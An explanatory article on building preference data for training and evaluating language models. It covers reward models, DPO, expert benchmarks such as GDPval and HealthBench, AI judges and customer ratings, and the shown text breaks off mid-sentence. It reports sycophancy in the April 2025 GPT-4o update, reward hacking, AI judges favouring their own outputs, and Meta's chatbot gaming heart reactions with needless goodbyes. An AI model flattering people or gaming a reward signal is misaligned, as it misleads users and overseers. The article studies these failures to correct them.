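# Turning business quality that cannot be written as a formula into preference data: experts, customers, outcome metrics and AI judges

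## How judgments of quality become training data

Preference data are records of which of two outputs is better, or whether a single output is acceptable. Companies use them to train and evaluate language models on work whose quality cannot be written as a formula, such as replying to a customer who wants a refund but cannot have one.

Suppose the customer bought headphones 45 days ago, the hinge has cracked, and the shop accepts returns for 30 days. In one draft, the support agent refuses the return in a sentence, gives the reason, and adds that the two-year warranty covers the hinge, with a link to the repair form. In another, the agent thanks the customer warmly, apologises twice, cites the refund policy and never mentions the warranty. Most managers would send the first draft, but counting politeness words would favour the second. A length limit would do little, because a short reply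 can be clear or curt. Both drafts would pass a check for the words "refund" and "policy", but so would a reply that wrongly promises the money back. The shop could add a rule about warranties, but it wouldn't cover other problems, such as a lost parcel.

Between 2017 and 2022, researchers worked out how to train models on human judgments instead of formulas. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, which people recognise at sight but which is hard to reward by formula. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) moved the method to text in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Summaries were usually scored with ROUGE, a formula that measures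 overlap with a summary written by a person. The researchers called ROUGE a rough proxy, or measurable stand-in, for quality. Readers judged summaries better when the model was optimised for human preferences than when it was optimised for ROUGE. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to written requests of all kinds and produced OpenAI's InstructGPT.

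A shop that wants to do the same can get verdicts from four sources. Its experts and staff can read drafts and choose between them. Customers can rate the replies they receive, or reveal an opinion by what they do next, which is called implicit feedback. The shop can wait for an outcome metric, a measured result such as whether the customer disputes the card payment. Or it can give the drafts to an AI judge, a language model instructed or trained to grade outputs. The verdicts from these sources will not always match in the headphones case. A customer may give an excellent reply a thumbs-down because the answer was no, and a customer who never writes again may have had the hinge repaired or may have given up.

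### The forms a judgment can take

Judgments of quality most often enter training as preference pairs, which are two outputs for the same request with one marked as better. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people to give than absolute scores in some domains, and just as useful for learning. Many people can pick the better of two refusals even if they could not write a good one themselves.

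A preference pair records which reply was chosen but not how good either one is, so both may be wrong. The chosen answer is often only better than the alternative on the screen, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on learning from human feedback.

A pair also doesn't record how much better the winner is. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that this omission matters. Two managers might agree on the winner of every pair but disagree about whether medicine or spelling matters more. Their preference data would be identical, but one would want the model that is better at medical questions and the other the model that is better at spelling, so no algorithm that uses only the pairs could satisfy both. Whitfill and Slocum propose asking raters how much they would pay to swap the worse reply for the better one, which added roughly 6–10%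 to the time per label. In a small experiment where raters could also state which of two whole models they preferred, training on these amounts selected the preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for plain pairs. The gains were smaller in full-scale training on real labels, and the raters never actually had to pay the amounts they stated.

A pass/fail label needs only one output, so it suits a live service, where the customer sees a single reply. It also shows whether a reply is good enough to send, which a comparison between two replies does not. However, it doesn't distinguish between replies that pass. If the warranty draft and a bare but accurate refusal both pass, the labels won't train a model to favor the warranty draft. Two supervisors may also use different standards for what passes.

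Ratings, usually from 1 to 5, record some of the degrees between good and bad. But raters give many replies the same number, and the steps between numbers have no fixed size, so a 5 is not five times as good as a 1. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated two replies to each request separately, then had to choose between them, with no ties allowed. When both replies had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases.

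Wang and colleagues also trained scoring models on each kind of label, using the same requests and replies. On RewardBench, which tests whether such a model picks the better of two answers, the model trained on ratings scored 93.0 and the one trained on comparisons scored 92.7. Training first on ratings and then on comparisons gave 93.7. The comparisons score of 92.7 depended on training that used whether the winner was "slightly better", "better" or "much better"; using only which reply won gave 91.5. These are 2024 models answering general requests, and the gaps are small. For a company deciding what to collect, recording the strength of a preference seems more valuable than choosing between ratings and comparisons. The researchers also tried converting ratings into comparisons, but the resulting scoring models were comparatively weak.

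Finally, a rater can grade a reply criterion by criterion against a rubric, a written list of what to look for. For the headphones, the criteria might include whether the stated reason is correct and whether the customer learns about the warranty. The grades show where a reply failed. But a rubric omits anything its writer forgot, and the total depends on weights somebody has to choose, so a charming reply with the wrong warranty period can outscore a blunt, accurate one. Raters also have to be able to judge each criterion from the text. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers answer yes/no questions, such as whether an output was inappropriate for a customer assistant. They stopped asking whether an output was "potentially harmful" because labelers had to speculate about how someone would use it.

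### From wins to scores

Almost every developer, according to Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of the course that accompanies the textbook, trains on pairs and keeps any ratings on the side. The standard way to get from pairs to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assigns each output a score and makes the chance of a win depend only on the gap between two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

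Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, which estimates each player's chance of winning from the difference between their ratings. If the ratings are equal, each player has an estimated 50% chance.

Inverting the formula gives the gap between two scores as the natural logarithm of wins divided by losses. If the shop's staff prefer draft A to draft B 75% of the time, the gap is ln(75/25) = ln 3, or about 1.10. If they prefer B to draft C 60% of the time, the gap is ln(60/40) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Gaps add, so A's score is ln 4.5, or about 1.50, above C's, and the formula predicts that A will beat C about 82% of the time, although nobody has compared them. If C has a score of 0, then B has 0.41 and A has 1.50. Adding 100 to all three scores would not change the gaps or the predicted win rates.

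The shop can test the 82% prediction by having staff compare A with C. It will fail if people judge the pairs on different grounds. They might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for tone and C to A for brevity, and no set of scores can reproduce all three preferences. People also make mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% chance that the rater had answered at random, which caps any predicted win rate at 95%.

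Whitfill and Slocum's more basic objection is that a win rate measures how many people notice a difference, not how much it matters. Nearly everyone will prefer a reply without an obvious spelling error to the same reply with one, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the formula gives both improvements about the same gap. In the refund case, a typo and a false statement about the customer's legal rights could count equally.

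### Training on the scores

Three drafts are easy to score by counting wins, but a support desk sends thousands of new replies a day. A reward model, which is a model that learns from preference data to give any output a score, covers the ones nobody has compared. The usual construction, which Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, describes in detail, starts from an existing language model and adds a small layer that produces a single number in place of the next word. Training then goes pair by pair:

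1. The model reads the request with the chosen reply and produces a score, then does the same with the rejected reply.
2. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the gap between the scores into a probability that the chosen reply wins.
3. The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is minus the logarithm of that probability. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the chosen reply leads by 2 points it falls to 0.13, and if it trails by 2 points it rises to 2.13.
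4. The training program adjusts the model's internal weights slightly to lower the loss, and moves on.

Ouyang and colleagues collected pairs faster by asking labelers to rank four to nine replies at once, which yields six to 36 pairs per ranking. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled them together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted, learning the particular examples too closely. Processing all the pairs from one request together fixed this. The model predicted the choices of labelers who had supplied its training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time. The labelers agreed with one another in about 73% of cases, so there was little room to do better.

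A reward score is meaningful only when compared with another score for the same request. Wang and colleagues' best reward model gave scores from about −33 to 3 on the test set, with no defined cutoff above which replies are acceptable. A shop that wants to block bad replies automatically therefore also needs pass/fail labels to set a threshold.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. The language model writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring replies become more probable. People need not label anything at this point; Ouyang and colleagues ran it on 31,000 requests without human labels. But the reward model has only learned from the kinds of reply that people compared, and a language model that wanders far from them may find text that scores well and reads badly, which is one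 route to reward hacking. So developers subtract a penalty:

reward = score − β × ln(probability of the reply now / its probability under the starting model)

The number β sets how strict the penalty is. If a reply has become 1,000 times more probable than it was at the start of training, the logarithm is 6.9, and with β at 0.1 the reply loses 0.69 points. Raising the probability of each word by about 7% is enough to make a hundred-word reply 1,000 times more probable. The average of this logarithm over many replies is called the KL divergence, so the penalty is commonly called the "KL penalty". According to Stiennon and colleagues, it keeps the model near outputs that the reward model can score reliably and discourages the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer.

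Developers can then collect new comparisons of the improved model's replies and repeat the process. The early rounds produced large gains. Labelers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

### Skipping the reward model

Running two models and a reinforcement learning loop is complicated. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that a developer can instead train the language model directly on the pairs. They start from the penalised reward above. The ideal model for that reward has an exact formula, which multiplies the starting model's probability for each reply by e^(score/β) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

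That relation also runs backwards. From the ideal model and the starting model one can recover the score of any reply. It is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, plus a term that is the same for every reply to a given request. The shared term would be very expensive to compute, but the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so it cancels. What remains is the reward model's loss with the language model's own probabilities in place of the scores:

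loss = −ln P(chosen beats rejected), where each reply's score is β × ln(probability now / probability at the start)

Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made the warranty draft 1,000 times more probable and the effusive draft 1,000 times less probable. Their implied scores are 0.69 and −0.69, and the predicted chance that the warranty draft is preferred is about 80%. Pairs get more weight the larger the model's error on them, so those it ranks in the wrong order change the model most.

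Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no new replies during training and no separate reward model, which makes it attractive to a company with a small technical team. A known flaw is that its loss depends only on the gap between the two replies. Lambert explains in *Lecture 6* that the loss can fall even as the chosen reply becomes less probable, as long as the rejected reply's probability falls faster. DPO also learns from a fixed set of pairs, whereas reinforcement learning uses scores on new replies that the model writes as it changes.

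Wang and colleagues compared DPO and reinforcement learning using the same preference data. On Arena Hard, a benchmark on which an AI judge compares answers, their best DPO model scored 52.9 and their best reinforcement learning model 85.0. This gap calls for some caution because the reinforcement learning model's answers were about 45% longer and an AI judge scored them. More recently, Lambert also favored reinforcement learning, describing DPO as a way to build a solid model but not the best one. He noted that the developers of Olmo 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, both from late 2025, still used DPO or a mixture containing it.

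### Using the same data only to evaluate

A company can use preference data without training a model, to choose between two commercial models or between two sets of instructions for one model. The usual measure is the win rate, the share of requests on which raters prefer one version's output. Ouyang and colleagues reported their main results as win rates, finding that labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. Win rates from small samples are imprecise; if staff prefer the new version on 60 of 100 requests, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the true rate could be close to 50%.

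Examples used for training make a poor test because the model has already adapted to them. Ouyang and colleagues kept all requests from some customers out of the training data, rather than just setting aside individual requests, to test how well the model served people it had not learned from.

Human judgments can also test an AI judge. For this a company assembles a reference set, a collection of examples with trusted human labels, and compares the judge's verdicts with them. Take 100 replies to refund requests:

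| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person passes | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Person fails | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

They agree on 85 replies, which sounds good. But most of the replies are fine, and two raters who mostly say "pass" will agree often without reading a word. Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that chance would produce. The person passes 90% and the judge 85%, so by chance both would pass 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of replies and both would fail 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5%, which makes 78% in all. Kappa is the agreement above chance as a share of the most that was possible:

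kappa = (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) ≈ 0.32

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement, so 0.32 is poor. A judge that passed every reply would agree with the person 90% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

Kappa also measures agreement between people, and filtering the data first can raise it. Wang and colleagues used a version that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. They found 0.489 for their raw comparisons and 0.878 for the final set, after dropping outlying votes, requests on which annotators were far apart, and requests with no clear winner. The higher figure describes agreement only on the easier cases that remained, so it does not show how well the annotators usually agreed.

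Sensitivity and specificity show which mistakes a judge makes. Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, here 80 of 90, or 89%. Specificity is the share of bad outputs that it rejects, here 5 of 10, or 50%, so half of the bad replies would reach customers. A company that knows both rates can correct the judge's overall pass rate for its errors. But an estimate of specificity from ten bad replies is very rough, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 76%. If most outputs for a task are good, someone therefore has to find extra bad ones for the reference set.

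## Experts: GDPval's comparisons and HealthBench's criteria

Expert judgment is often the most trusted source of preference data, but it is expensive. In 2025 OpenAI published two tests that collect expert judgment in different ways. For GDPval, a test of AI on office work, professionals compared finished documents without being told whether a person or a model had made them. For HealthBench, a test of AI on health questions, physicians wrote criteria for a good answer in each conversation, and an AI judge applied them.

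### Comparing finished work

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, then picked about five occupations per sector with the highest total pay among those done mostly on a computer. That gave 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, film editors and concierges. They rejected about 90% of the experts who applied. Those they hired had at least four years of experience, with an average of 14, and had passed a video interview, a background check and a quiz.

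The experts turned work from their own careers into 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. Each task consists of a request, usually some reference files, and a professional's finished work. In one task, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii must produce an illustrated PDF guide to the club's reservation system. Reviewers checked every task at least three times. A typical task took a professional about seven hours.

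OpenAI used 220 of the GDPval tasks for the published results. Seven models attempted each task three times, and three professionals from the occupation compared each attempt with the human product, so each model had nine comparisons per task and 1,980 in total. Graders could declare a tie, and they wrote down their reasons. They could sometimes guess where a file came from, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

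GPT-4o beat the human product 12.5% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 39.0% of the time. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. Scores then rose quickly. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and a 2026 conference poster by Patwardhan and colleagues put the top model at roughly 74%, counting ties. A human baseline becomes less useful as models pass it, so the researchers suggest eventually replacing the human products with the work of strong models.

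A win rate doesn't show whether the losing work was usable, so Patwardhan and colleagues gave other experts a sample of the GPT-5 products that had lost. These experts rated roughly 29% of them unfit for use, including about 3% that would have been catastrophic, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis or insulted a customer. In another 23% of ratings, the expert preferred the model's version. The remaining half or so were acceptable but weaker than the human product.

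The graders' written reasons also helped OpenAI improve GPT-5's results. The researchers used a model to sort the reasons into types of failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro left out a requested file in 7.8% of samples and GPT-5 in 1.4%. Formatting was broken in 5.1% of GPT-5's samples and 2.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's. Graders cited factual errors in only 2–3% of each model's samples. The researchers then told GPT-5 to run general checks before submitting, such as converting its files to images and inspecting them, and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

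Experts may give appearance too much weight. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that Claude Opus 4.1 won 45–50% of comparisons on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides but did much worse on plain text, and suggested that layout and visual design influenced the graders. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the plain-text tasks come from different occupations, so the gap may have other causes. Layout is also part of the job when the product is a slide deck. A company can test for this bias by showing some graders the same content without the formatting and checking whether the winner changes.

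### Testing agents on freelance projects

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real, paid freelance projects and measured how often human evaluators judged the agent's work at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Anthropic reports in *Claude Fable 5.2* that the model had reached 41.3% by November 2026, about twice the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 (21.3%) and GPT-6 Astra (20.8%).

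The best agent scored 2.5% around the time Claude Opus 4.1 was matching or beating professionals on nearly half of GDPval's tasks. Both tests measured whether the AI's work was as good as a professional's, so the choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference. In GDPval, the model receives the full context in the request and has one attempt to produce the work, without consulting a client. GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI shortened the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data.

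Researchers also disagree about which occupations to test. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) call selecting tasks by share of GDP a mistake, because they expect AI revenue to concentrate in a few fields such as chip design and cybersecurity. The best model scores 12% on their benchmark. A company has an easier choice because it can randomly sample the requests it receives.

### An automated grader for GDPval

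Each comparison took a GDPval grader over an hour, so OpenAI also built an automated grader based on GPT-5. It receives the request, the reference files, two products and a rubric that experts wrote, and picks the better product. It agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time.

Patwardhan and colleagues calculated agreement by scoring a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, then subtracting the difference between two graders' scores from 1. A win and a tie therefore count as half an agreement, and two graders who tossed coins would agree 50% of the time. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work is easiest to tell from a professional's. Chance probably contributes too. If two graders each picked GPT-4o's product at random 12.5% of the time and the human product otherwise, they would agree on 78% of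 verdicts. The averages therefore overstate agreement on the strongest models, which a company is most likely to be choosing between.

The automated grader also agreed less with experts about capable OpenAI models, which the researchers connect with evidence that models often favour their own responses. The average gap of five points understates the problem, because an AI judge can repeat the same bias in every comparison, while individual experts' quirks partly cancel out when several people grade the same work. A company using this grader to choose between GPT-5 and a competitor could pick the wrong one even after thousands of comparisons. OpenAI recommends human comparison over the automated grader, which the 2026 poster still describes as experimental.

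### Writing criteria for each conversation

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations about health. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians in 60 countries, who wrote more than 48,000 criteria, about ten per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. An AI judge reads the conversation and decides separately for each criterion whether the model's reply meets it.

Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide in the UK government's library of AI tests, illustrates the scoring with a woman who has type 2 diabetes. Her doctor wants her to start insulin, but she is afraid of needles and low blood sugar. In the table, reply A meets all the positive criteria and receives no penalties. A hypothetical reply B ignores her fear of needles and invents a test result.

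| Criterion | Points available | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why patients need insulin | +5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gives safety monitoring instructions | +7 | 7 | 7 |
| Addresses the fear of needles | +6 | 6 | 0 |
| Advises asking a clinician about doses | +4 | 4 | 4 |
| Invents clinical information | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| Is too technical | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 22 | 8 |

The score is the total divided by the sum of the positive points, which is 22 here. Reply A gets 22/22 = 1.0 and reply B gets 8/22 ≈ 0.36. A reply with enough penalties can score below 0, but the final average across conversations is limited to between 0 and 1.

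Because HealthBench adds up points, a reply that met every positive criterion but invented a test result would score 14/22 (0.64), higher than the 11/22 (0.50) for a cautious reply that earned only the points for monitoring and doses. A company that would never send a reply with invented facts should reject such replies before adding up any points.

The criteria also favour thorough answers. Completeness accounts for 39% of them, accuracy for 33% and communication quality for only 8%. Physicians who wrote answers without AI scored 0.13. Those who could use responses from OpenAI's April 2025 models scored 0.48, and the models alone scored 0.49. One plausible reason physicians scored so low without AI is that they write short answers, which miss many of the criteria. If so, the criteria describe answers that physicians approve of in principle but wouldn't normally write.

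### Checking the AI judge against physicians

OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as HealthBench's judge and tested it on 34 criteria that recur across many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the data from this test, in which 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on whether a reply met a criterion. Because most replies passed, OpenAI used macro F1 rather than simple agreement to score the judge. Macro F1 scores "met" and "not met" verdicts separately and averages the two, so a judge that always answered "met" would get only about 0.44.

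GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. When OpenAI compared physicians with one another in the same way, they scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation. The judge therefore agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

Written criteria do not make scores comparable between judges. Inspect Evals ran HealthBench with a smaller judge, GPT-4o mini, on 250 of the conversations that use the recurring criteria. OpenAI's o1 had an error rate of 20%, compared with 8% in the original results, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 22%, compared with 12%. The change of judge may not explain the whole difference, because the run covered only a sample of the conversations. Still, a company that switches judges should rescore its old outputs before comparing them with new ones.

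### What comparisons and criteria each capture

An expert who compares two pieces of work can respond to anything in them, including qualities the expert couldn't have listed beforehand. A lawyer may see at once that one brief is more persuasive but struggle to say why. A verdict alone doesn't show a developer what to fix, so GDPval's written reasons were valuable. HealthBench's criteria show the developer that a reply failed to address the fear of needles, but the score leaves out anything the physicians didn't write down.

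The two methods can also rank models differently. AA-Briefcase, a test of office work in Anthropic's table of results, has both a rubric score and an Elo rating from head-to-head comparisons. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 61.8% on the rubric and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61.2%, but their Elo ratings were 1611 and 1800. On the usual Elo scale, that 189-point gap means Opus 5.5 should win about 75% of direct comparisons. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest rubric score, at 66.1%, but its Elo rating of 1785 was slightly below Opus 5.5's. The rubric seems to have largely left out whatever made Opus 5.5's work preferable, or given it too few points.

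A company can combine the methods by having experts compare a few hundred outputs and explain their choices, then turning the most frequent reasons into criteria. It can then check whether scoring new pairs by these criteria produces the same winners as the experts' choices. Where the results differ, an expert can read the pair and work out what the criteria are missing. The company can use the finished criteria for evaluation or to set rewards in training, which a later section covers.

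### Learning from disagreement

In OpenAI's test, physicians agreed with one another on about 77.5% of cases, where a case is one reply judged on one criterion. Because 77% of the verdicts were "met", chance alone would produce about 65% agreement. Cohen's kappa is therefore roughly 0.36, so even experts applying a written criterion can agree only modestly more often than chance.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between physicians, such as some being stricter than others, explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, while differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on physicians' own inconsistency. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so retraining or dismissing strict graders would have done little to reduce disagreement.

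Missing information mattered more. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled the conversations by type of uncertainty. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. When the conversation was clear but the medical evidence was uncertain, they disagreed on 13.4%. Physicians can apparently agree on how to answer a question that medicine hasn't settled, but they have more trouble when they don't know enough about the patient. A support supervisor has the same problem when judging a refund reply without the order date or warranty terms, and the shop can fix it by showing graders both.

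More information won't remove most of the disagreement, though, because the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of it. Borgohain and Mariathas also tried to predict which cases physicians would disagree on. Predictions based on the text of the conversation, reply and criterion were no better than chance, and those based on simple features such as length were only slightly better. A company can't rely on such predictions to find the cases that need a second opinion, so it should have two experts grade a random sample.

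Physicians agreed most readily about replies that were clearly good or clearly bad, and split on the borderline ones. A split vote can therefore indicate that a reply is borderline. A company that keeps only the majority verdict loses this information and treats the dissenter as mistaken. In HealthBench, 94% of cases had only two graders, so a disagreement usually meant one vote each way and no majority. Keeping both votes lets a developer give the case less weight in training or send it to a third expert.

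Disagreement between physicians also limits how well any AI judge can score. Borgohain and Mariathas argue that the judge's 0.709 probably reflects this limit rather than a weakness of the model. But a judge could agree with physicians more often than the 77.5% of the time they agree with each other. If each case has two graders, a judge that matched every unanimous verdict would also match one of the two physicians on every split case, and so would agree with about 89% of individual verdicts. Physicians agree with each other less often than this because each sometimes departs from the common view. An AI judge that performs as well as a single expert may therefore still have plenty of room to improve.

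### Cost and fatigue

A GDPval expert took an average of 109 minutes to assess a piece of work for a task they hadn't graded before, which cost about $86 at typical wages. Doing the task took 404 minutes and cost $361, so checking the work cost about a quarter as much as doing it. Checking also reduces the time a model saves in everyday use. GPT-5 was about 90 times faster than a professional, but if an expert checks its work and redoes the task whenever the result falls short of the human version, the expected time is 5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes, only 11% less than doing the task without the model.

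The 1,980 comparisons for one model took at least 1,980 hours, so at GDPval's minimum pay of $40 an hour, the grading cost OpenAI at least $79,000 per model. Experts also have to make new comparisons for each new model. HealthBench's physicians wrote their criteria once, and the AI judge can apply them to any number of models, so the criteria's cost per test falls the more a company uses them. If a company already employs experts, as Netflix employs writers, comparing outputs or writing criteria takes hours away from their normal work.

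Tired or hurried experts may also judge less carefully. OpenAI occasionally paid GDPval's experts bonuses to work faster, subject to quality checks. It let them decide how much to do in a session, monitored how long they took, and had reviewers flag work that showed little effort. These precautions address rushing, but not the lapses of experts who spend the usual time and pay less attention by the end of the day. The experts also didn't receive their items in random order, so fatigue could have affected some tasks more than others.

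A more direct check is to show experts some items twice, on different days, without telling them. HealthBench's physicians never graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of their disagreement came from individual physicians being inconsistent, and it could be a lot. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Averaging several verdicts will help if experts often contradict their own earlier verdicts. If they are consistent and still disagree, they have different standards, and somebody in the company has to decide which one applies.

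### Whether experts want what customers want

Professionals graded GDPval's products and physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, but neither test used judgments from the clients or patients who would use the work. Experts can spot a wrong dose or an unenforceable clause that most customers would miss, so their judgment should count for more on accuracy. But only the woman with diabetes knows whether a reply has made her less afraid of needles. The example rubric assigns 6 of its 22 points to addressing that fear, while a patient who is about to refuse insulin might assign it most of the points.

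A company can measure the difference by asking experts and customers to choose between the same pairs of outputs, then reading the pairs they disagree on. For the cracked headphones, support agents might prefer a reply that gives the full warranty terms, while customers prefer one that opens with the link to the repair form. The shop has good reason to follow its customers if both replies are accurate, but it should follow its agents if customers prefer a reply that wrongly promises a refund.

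## Customer ratings: ChatGPT's thumbs and Meta's heart reactions

Some customers will rate an AI system's replies for free by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and a popular service can collect far more of these ratings than it could buy from experts. But customers choose whether to rate, and they usually rate a reply before they know whether it helped. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on such ratings to ChatGPT's training, then withdrew the new version within days because it flattered people.

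### The GPT-4o rollback

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tended to please people at the expense of honesty. Besides flattering them, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

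The update combined several changes, including better use of customer feedback, memory of earlier chats and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. Suppose the main reward scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, and each of two changes adds 0.6 points to the flattering reply. With either change alone, the honest reply still leads by 0.4 points. With both, the flattering reply leads by 0.2, and training starts to favour it.

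OpenAI knew that it had added the thumbs reward and that the updated model was more sycophantic, but it only inferred that the reward contributed to the sycophancy. In what it called an early assessment, it wrote that ratings had "likely" amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable replies. It didn't report retraining the model without the thumbs reward, which would have shown how much the ratings mattered. It was less sure about memory, which had made sycophancy worse in some cases but not, as far as it knew, in general. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and described thumbs ratings as a regular part of how it shapes its models. The update therefore seems to have increased the ratings' influence rather than introduced them.

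Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of people who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good results and decided to launch.

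OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so the test partly measured the same approval that the new reward had trained the model to win. A company that trains on a rating needs at least one launch test that does not depend on that rating.

OpenAI has since committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, such as its honesty or personality, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

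### Training on heart reactions

OpenAI gave no figures for the effect of its thumbs reward, but Meta has published an experiment with a similar reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta AI, the company's chatbot, to earn heart reactions, which people give by holding a finger on a message and choosing the heart. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get a heart.

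The researchers chose hearts partly because they correlated with continued use. When the share of messages a new user hearted on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. People who already enjoy the chatbot may be more likely both to give hearts and to return, so this doesn't show that earning more hearts makes people stay.

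Han and colleagues then built a reward model from a million messages. They labelled each message 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not, and chose the messages so that 10% had hearts. Given one message with a heart and one without, the model scored the hearted one higher about 85% of the time. It also predicted the results of live tests. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average score it gave to replies to a fixed set of 10,000 requests had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts. But it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people seldom heart a refusal.

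A heart reaction labels a single reply instead of comparing two. To measure how much this matters, Han and colleagues took a public set of preference pairs and randomly discarded one reply from each. A model trained on the remaining replies was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two replies than one trained on the full pairs. A company with enough labels that reflect quality can therefore train a model to rank replies without showing customers two at a time.

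For the main experiment, the researchers trained three versions of the chatbot. All three used a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3, both based on annotators' judgments. They differed in the weight of the heart reward, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. During training, the model wrote four replies to each request and learned from the highest-scoring one. Each version then answered at least a million requests in a live A/B test.

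| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test requests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise is an increase from 1,000 hearts per million replies to about 1,280. The 9.7% rise is much less certain, with a margin of error from about 1% to 19%. Even that margin is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats requests as independent, although one person may have sent many of them.

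Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but only the gap between two reward scores is meaningful. The loss is real but modest, since by the Bradley-Terry formula a gap of 0.25 points gives the original version's reply about a 56% chance of being preferred to the most heart-driven version's reply under the helpfulness model.

The most visible change was a warmer, more cheerful tone, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The version with a weight of 0.3 also learned to say goodbye for no reason. When someone typed gibberish, it wished them a fantastic day and said "bye", then did the same on each later turn. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart, because people often give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation. Both heart-trained versions also asked about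 half as many follow-up questions as the original.

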